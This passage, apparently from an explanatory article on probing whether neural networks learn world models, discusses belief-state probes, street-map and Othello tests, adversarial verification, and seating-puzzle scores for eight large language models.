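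Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello. A network trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

### What the researcher must already know

To calculate the correct belief states, Shai and colleagues needed to know every hidden state and probability in the process that produced their data. Vafa and colleagues needed the complete street map. Richens and colleagues' procedure needs a list of states and an agent that can understand goals about them.

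Nobody has a comparable description of the process that produces ordinary text. Shai and colleagues expect calculating the correct belief states to become impossible as processes and sequences get larger. Even for a board game, a belief state would need more numbers than a transformer's residual stream contains, so the network would have to compress it. Researchers would then need to know what the compression discards to predict exactly what the probe should find.

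Other methods avoid some of these requirements, but researchers still have to propose a model. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a probe in which they repeatedly train a network on small artificial datasets and examine how it generalizes. To test whether a network trained on planetary orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics, for example, they would propose Newton's laws and check whether the network tends to learn new functions that obey them.

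*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests networks with adversarial sequences, which are chosen to expose errors. Unlike the method Vafa and colleagues used, this one doesn't require deciding how probable a continuation must be to count as allowed. The paper also cites their work as a warning that a probe can make an unsound model look sound.

Vafa and colleagues applied some of these checks to eight large language models, using puzzles about seating three people, where every possible arrangement is known. GPT-4 solved all the fully specified puzzles but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction. The researchers write that no model scored above 0.40 for compression, but their table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

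The belief-state experiments all used small networks. Riechers and colleagues expect the largest models to use similar representations, but they didn't test any. The closest evidence from natural language that Shai and colleagues cite comes from Pal and colleagues, who found that a single hidden vector contains information about several future tokens (words or parts of words). They predicted more distant tokens most accurately from the middle layers.

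A researcher who doesn't know the hidden states could extend that approach by using tests as the probe's targets. The probe would learn to predict whether a particular continuation followed in real text, and its output would estimate that continuation's probability. The researcher would still have to choose the continuations, and most exact sequences of more than a few words are too rare to provide enough examples.
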